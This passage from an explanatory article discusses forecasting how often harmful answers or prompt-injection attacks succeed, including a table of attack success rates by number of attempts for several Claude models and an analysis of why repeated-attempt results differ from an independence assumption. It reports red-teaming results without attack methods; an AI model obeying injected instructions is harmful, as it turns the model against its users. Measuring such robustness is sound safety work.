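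Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a developer can compute without sampling. A model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings, so this probability is lower than q. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for useful information in any wording. The forecast of the highest q was off by 17 percentage points on average, and was right 75% of the time about whether the highest q would exceed 50%.

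The method relies on future prompts resembling the test prompts. That is plausible for ordinary users but not for attackers who adjust their prompts to the model, and the researchers did not test that kind of change in prompts. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, far less than is needed to go from a typical test set to the billions of prompts that a popular service receives.

### Published results by number of attempts

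Some developers now report how an attack's success rate rises with repeated attempts, mainly for prompt injection. They publish these results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, separates the results by task, number of attempts and safeguards. The table combines those figures with results for other Claude models from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

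| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Benchmark by the security company Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
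| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

A single-attempt test would have made Opus 4.5 look much safer than it was against a persistent attacker. The independence formula would have made it look too weak, because it assumes that every attack has the same 4.7% chance on each attempt, so that 38% would succeed within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The observed rates were 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that some attacks were much less likely to succeed than others. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the share of attacks that had not yet succeeded fell from 66.4% to 37%. If it fell by the same proportion between 100 and 1,000 attempts, about 79% of attacks would succeed within 1,000.

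Opus 5's attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts is a clear improvement on Opus 4.8's result in the same test, but it isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.5's results, which come from a different benchmark. No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though if each scenario counts as one independent draw, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for injected instructions.

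The UK's AI Security Institute worked with Gray Swan on a benchmark called ART, for which Anthropic reports results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found results by number of attempts for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but only a single score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Google had published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.
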